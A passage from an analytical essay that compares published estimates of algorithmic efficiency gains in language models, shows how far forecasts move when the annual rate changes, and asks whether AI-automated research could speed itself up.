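| Cunningham and colleagues | 2019–2026 | GPT-2's level | Training time to a fixed loss | Not stated | 2.5 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 2019–2025 | Leading non-Chinese models | Time horizon | Slopes within model families | 3.5 (2 to 37) |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Cheapest model at each level | Ten benchmarks | Threshold | 16 (median) or 60 (weighted mean) |
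| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | Early 2026 | All training, including post-training | General capability | Judgement | 10 (2 to 50) |
| Moore's law | Long-run trend | Computer chips | Transistors per chip | Industry trend | 1.4 |
| Linear programming, Bixby | 1988–1995 | Large problems | Solving time | Old and new software | 2.7 |
| Linear programming, Koch and colleagues | About 2001–2020 | Test problems | Solving time | Old and new software | 1.1 |

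The two rows for linear programming show that fast early rates may not last. Extending Bixby's rate for another 19 years from 2001 would have given a forecast gain of more than 100 million times. The actual gain was 9-fold, though Koch and colleagues thought the larger achievement was solving problems that couldn't be solved at all before.

Linear programming is also a favorable comparison. Ho and colleagues cite a survey by Sherry and Thompson of more than 100 families of algorithms. For problems with a million inputs, between 30% and 43% improved faster than Moore's law, while many others hardly improved. People study language models because these models have improved so much. A forecaster who picks the comparison class after seeing which fields did well will overestimate progress over the next decade.

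A base rate from a more closely related field can still be useful. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a calculator for forecasting advanced AI, bases its rate of algorithmic progress on Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate for computer vision, which is 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or a factor of 2.5. The later estimate for language models was almost the same. In reinforcement learning, Dorner found that the amount of experience a program needs to learn a task halved every 5 to 18 months, which is an efficiency gain of 1.6 to 5.3 times a year.

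### What a wrong rate costs

Modest differences between annual rates compound into large ones within a few years. Cunningham and colleagues cite rates of 1.5 times a year for small training runs and 2.5 for the largest ones, and Ho guesses 10. Over four years, these compound to about 5, 39 and 10,000. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would then take 2 × 10²⁵, 2.6 × 10²⁴ or 10²² FLOP. At the slowest rate, it would still take a wealthy company to afford the training run, while at the fastest the run would use less compute than a typical notable model did in 2023.

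Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" forecast may be an example of such an error. She estimated the compute needed for transformative AI from comparisons with the human brain and other biological processes, then projected when someone could afford it. Her median date was around 2050. According to Ho's essay for Epoch AI, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that this may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated software progress. Ho thinks her latest estimate is probably in the 2030s.

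Changing one rate can move a forecast that far. Suppose a capability needs a million times more effective compute than the largest run so far, and actual compute grows only as fast as Moore's law. If software efficiency also grows by a factor of 1.4 a year, effective compute doubles every year and reaches the required level in 20 years. If software efficiency grows by a factor of three a year, it takes under 10 years.

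Cotra arrived at her low figure by adjusting the measured rate downwards, because researchers measure progress on tasks that are easy to measure, and progress may be slower on others. That is still a fair objection to benchmark-based estimates, and Ho makes a smaller adjustment for it. Cotra's adjustment seems to have been too large, but we can't tell from one error how large it should be for a rate of 10.

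### Matching the rate to the question

Forecasting the progress of a leading developer that keeps increasing its training compute requires the rate at which its own best methods improve. The rates measured from recent leading models, 3.5 and 6 times a year, fit this purpose better than rates measured from 2012 onward. Most of Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 2.1 comes from transformers' growing lead over LSTMs, which doesn't help a company that already trains transformers. The forecaster also has to assume that compute will keep growing as it did while the rate was measured.

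Ho and colleagues' benchmark scale gives a rough check. The best models gained 0.55 points a year on it, and software improvements accounted for about 0.30 of that, by their central estimate. The remaining 0.25, divided by their slope of 0.168, corresponds to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year, which is close to the measured trend. Better software would thus account for slightly more than half of frontier progress, although estimates of its contribution from their three model families range from 0.1 to 0.5 points a year.

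A developer trying to match an existing model can expect faster progress, because it can learn from the leader's outputs and published methods and knows that the goal is achievable. MIRI's estimate covers only this case, which Scher calls catch-up progress. He applied the threshold method at about a dozen score levels. The slopes ranged from a factor of 2 per year at a score of 50 to a factor of 30,000 per year at a score of 45. The median is 16, and the geometric mean, weighted by how much Scher trusted each level, is about 60.

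One reader of the MIRI post objected that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 were driving the result, since their developers had used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, the median stayed at 16 and the weighted average fell to 44, and the reader accepted that the objection was wrong. But when Scher added models whose compute was less certain, one level showed a 27-quadrillion-fold gain per year, so the median is the better summary of data like these.

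Scher also compared two Alibaba models released about seven and a half months apart. Qwen3-30B-A3B outperformed Qwen2.5-72B with roughly a tenth of the training compute, which works out to an efficiency gain of about 40 times a year. The newer model reasons at length before answering, and it cost more to run on the benchmarks despite its smaller size. However, the two base models, before post-training, were also close in ability, so the longer reasoning is unlikely to explain the whole gain.

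Scher expected compute efficiency to improve 20-fold overall in the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. He and his critic disagreed more about the method than about what would happen. Scher forecast that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall 20-fold in a year, and the critic forecast a fall of about 13-fold.

If compute efficiency improves 16 times a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 10 months to match what the leader can do now. At 60 times a year it needs less than 7 months, and at the pretraining rate of 3 times a year it needs 25. A government that used the pretraining rate to predict when a dangerous capability would spread could therefore expect it more than a year too late.

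A small developer that trains from scratch on a fixed budget, without learning from larger models, should expect much slower progress. The rates for runs of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ FLOP are between 1.35 and 1.9 times a year. If the developer can use a stronger model as a teacher, it becomes a follower and the higher rates apply.

### Rates for the whole training process

Forecasts of what finished models will do need a rate that includes post-training. Whitfill and colleagues obtained one from the growth of time horizons. In logarithmic rates, their formula is

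growth in time horizon = e × (growth in training compute + software progress),

where e is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1%. To estimate e without any change in software, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, and found 0.454.

Round numbers roughly reproduce their result. Time horizons doubled every seven months, a logarithmic rate of 1.19 a year. Dividing by 0.454 gives 2.62, which implies that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew about fourfold a year, so software contributed the remaining factor of about 3.4. The estimate from their own data is 3.5, with a 95% interval of 2 to 37.

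Whitfill and colleagues warn that a slope from two model families may not hold for others. They estimated most of the time horizons in those families from other benchmarks, and METR's direct measurements of the Llama models were less careful than usual. The curve also flattened slightly at the top, partly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same amount of text. Correcting for this improved the fit.

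Ho's guess of 10 times a year is almost three times as high, but each estimate's range includes the other figure. Ho has doubts about his own figure, which implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are nearly a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, released almost six years earlier. In his essay for Epoch AI, he calls that crazy, given how similar the two designs are, and suggests better data and larger training runs as the explanation. He also suspects that progress sped up when post-training became important, in which case his figure may apply only to the last few years.

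### When a past rate can be extended

Extending a trend is safest when it is the sum of many small contributions, because a few failures then hardly change the total. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that two changes produced 88% of the gain up to 2023, the trend rests mainly on two events in eleven years. If such changes arrive at random at a constant average rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one every 45 years to two every three years. Even if the historical average is exactly right, there is a 48% chance that the next four years will bring no such change.

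In the earlier statistical study, Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer improved compute efficiency by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 46. On a logarithmic scale, this is about a fifth of the 22,000-fold gain, compared with 72% in the later reconstruction. In their formula, the transformer lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so they could not have detected an advantage that grows with compute. They also tested whether progress changed speed in any year from 2016 to 2020. Progress looked faster after every cut-off, but the difference was pronounced only for 2017, the year the transformer was introduced. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a smaller change.

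Time may also be the wrong variable. Training compute has grown so steadily that gains caused by larger training runs look the same as gains that come with time. Compute also affects software progress through experiments. Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find better methods by running experiments and that ideas get harder to find. In their model, the logarithmic rate of software progress settles at a fixed multiple of the growth rate of experiment compute. If all compute grew twofold a year instead of fourfold, software progress would slow from 3.5-fold to about 1.9-fold a year, and effective compute would grow less than fourfold a year instead of 14-fold.

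Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the model predicts that AI systems would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. For 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. With human researchers added to the model, halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR researchers expected slower compute growth to have a milder effect, because companies short of compute would invest more in better algorithms.

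If compute speeds up progress because old inventions yield larger gains in larger runs, a limit on the size of a single run is enough to slow measured progress. If progress depends on experiments instead, developers can keep improving as long as their total compute grows. Ho's observation that capabilities rose for a year without much growth in training runs fits the second explanation better. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, so experiments could expand a good deal without any growth in the largest runs.

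The best argument for extending the trend anyway is that different methods give similar answers. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates: Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time, Dario Amodei's guess of about 4 times a year, and a study of falling prices for using AI models, which found about 3 times a year after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho estimates a gain of 2 to 5 times a year by comparing two models directly. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 and scores far higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

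These estimates are less independent than they look. Several depend on the same database of training compute, and three attribute to software whatever progress compute doesn't explain. Amodei's figure is a guess, though he has access to private data. The price study measures the cost of running models, not of training them. OpenAI may have used a larger model to help train gpt-oss-20b. Still, the weaknesses differ between studies, so they are unlikely to have all raised a rate close to 1 to about 3. "Several times a year" is a reasonable base rate for leading developers over the next year or two, provided their compute keeps growing. The evidence isn't strong enough to choose between 3 and 10, and even 3 is a guess over ten years.

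Recent trends have also steepened. Ho and colleagues fitted a line with one bend to the scores of leading models and found that yearly gains nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 points. Extending the trend from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year. Their method falsely detected a speed-up in 38% of simulations without one, so the bend alone is weak evidence. But Anthropic's internal index rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and rates fitted to models up to 2025 may already be too low.

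### Progress with compute held fixed

If governments capped training runs or chips ran short, the relevant rate would be the rate of progress at constant compute. Forethought explains why the discovery of scale-dependence could raise or lower a forecast of this rate.

The reason to lower the estimate is the slow past rate at constant compute. Forethought's 13-month doubling time for runs of 10¹⁸ FLOP amounts to a 155-fold gain from 2017 to 2025. The switch to transformers gave about a 28-fold gain at 10¹⁷ FLOP and more at 10¹⁸. Everything else therefore contributed less than a 6-fold gain over eight years, or under 1.25-fold a year.

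Past rates of progress may be a poor guide to future ones. Forethought compares two pictures of research. In the first, researchers draw improvements from a single pool, and larger runs neither add to the pool nor change how much an improvement is worth. Past rates are then a good guide to future ones. In the second, each increase in compute opens a new pool of methods that would have been useless with less compute. A field that stopped scaling at 10³² FLOP might then have many good methods left to find, even if one that stopped at 10¹⁸ would have had few.

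Cunningham and colleagues use a deliberately extreme formula to show how scale-dependence misleads. The usual assumption is that capability C equals A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. They consider instead

C = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only up to the level of compute available. Suppose that A is far ahead of T and that T doubles every year. Capability then quadruples every year. An analyst who assumed C = A × T would attribute half of each year's logarithmic gain to compute and the other half to a yearly doubling in the quality of algorithms. If compute stopped growing, all progress would stop, however good the next algorithms were.

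But they also doubt that this has to be so. Developers may have favoured methods for large runs because they expected compute to grow, which economists would call directed technical change. On this view, the historical rate of progress at constant compute is a by-product of research on methods for larger runs, and a field limited to a fixed amount of compute could progress faster.

There is little evidence to settle the matter. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* collects comparisons of Qwen models trained with similar compute and finds gains equivalent to 1 to 10 times more compute a year, with the higher figures over longer periods. These results don't contradict the low rates for small runs, because the Qwen models are far larger than the ones in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments and the gains include those from post-training and possibly from stronger teachers. I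 would not treat 1.25 as a ceiling for a capped field, since nobody has yet observed a well-funded field working under a cap for years.

### Whether automated research would speed itself up

Forecasts that AI systems will rapidly improve themselves rely on the same base rates. AI systems that do AI research could produce better AI systems, which would do the research faster. Without more compute or people, this process keeps accelerating only if each round of improvement is larger than the one before.

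Cunningham and colleagues express this as a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is the logarithmic growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research effort;
- the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
- the number of points gained for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency, about 6.5.

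They assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so the return to research is 1. The second number then has to be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 15% more research effort per point. For comparison, engineers at Anthropic reported that AI had made them four times as productive over a period in which its models gained 16 points, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated.

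The conclusion depends heavily on the assumed rate of software progress. The next table repeats the calculation with other rates and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Software progress per year | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 0.37 | 42% |
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

If the rate of progress is 10 times a year and research effort has grown threefold, the reported 9% would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But effort has probably grown faster than that recently, which lowers the return, so 9% may not be enough. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by its own coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months.

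Scale-dependence further complicates the calculation, which treats a gain in algorithms as equivalent to the same gain in compute and credits all past software progress to research. If larger training runs produced much of that progress, research alone will achieve less than the historical return implies. In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho weighs the higher rate against this bottleneck and considers an explosive acceleration less likely than he had believed, though still possible. He gives about a 15% chance to an extreme version in which software improves 100,000-fold in one year.

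The bottleneck may be weaker for progress from data. AI systems could design better practice tasks for reinforcement learning without larger training runs, and Ho considers this a possible route to acceleration. No published rate measures that kind of progress separately, so we do not yet have a base rate for the case that matters most to these forecasts.
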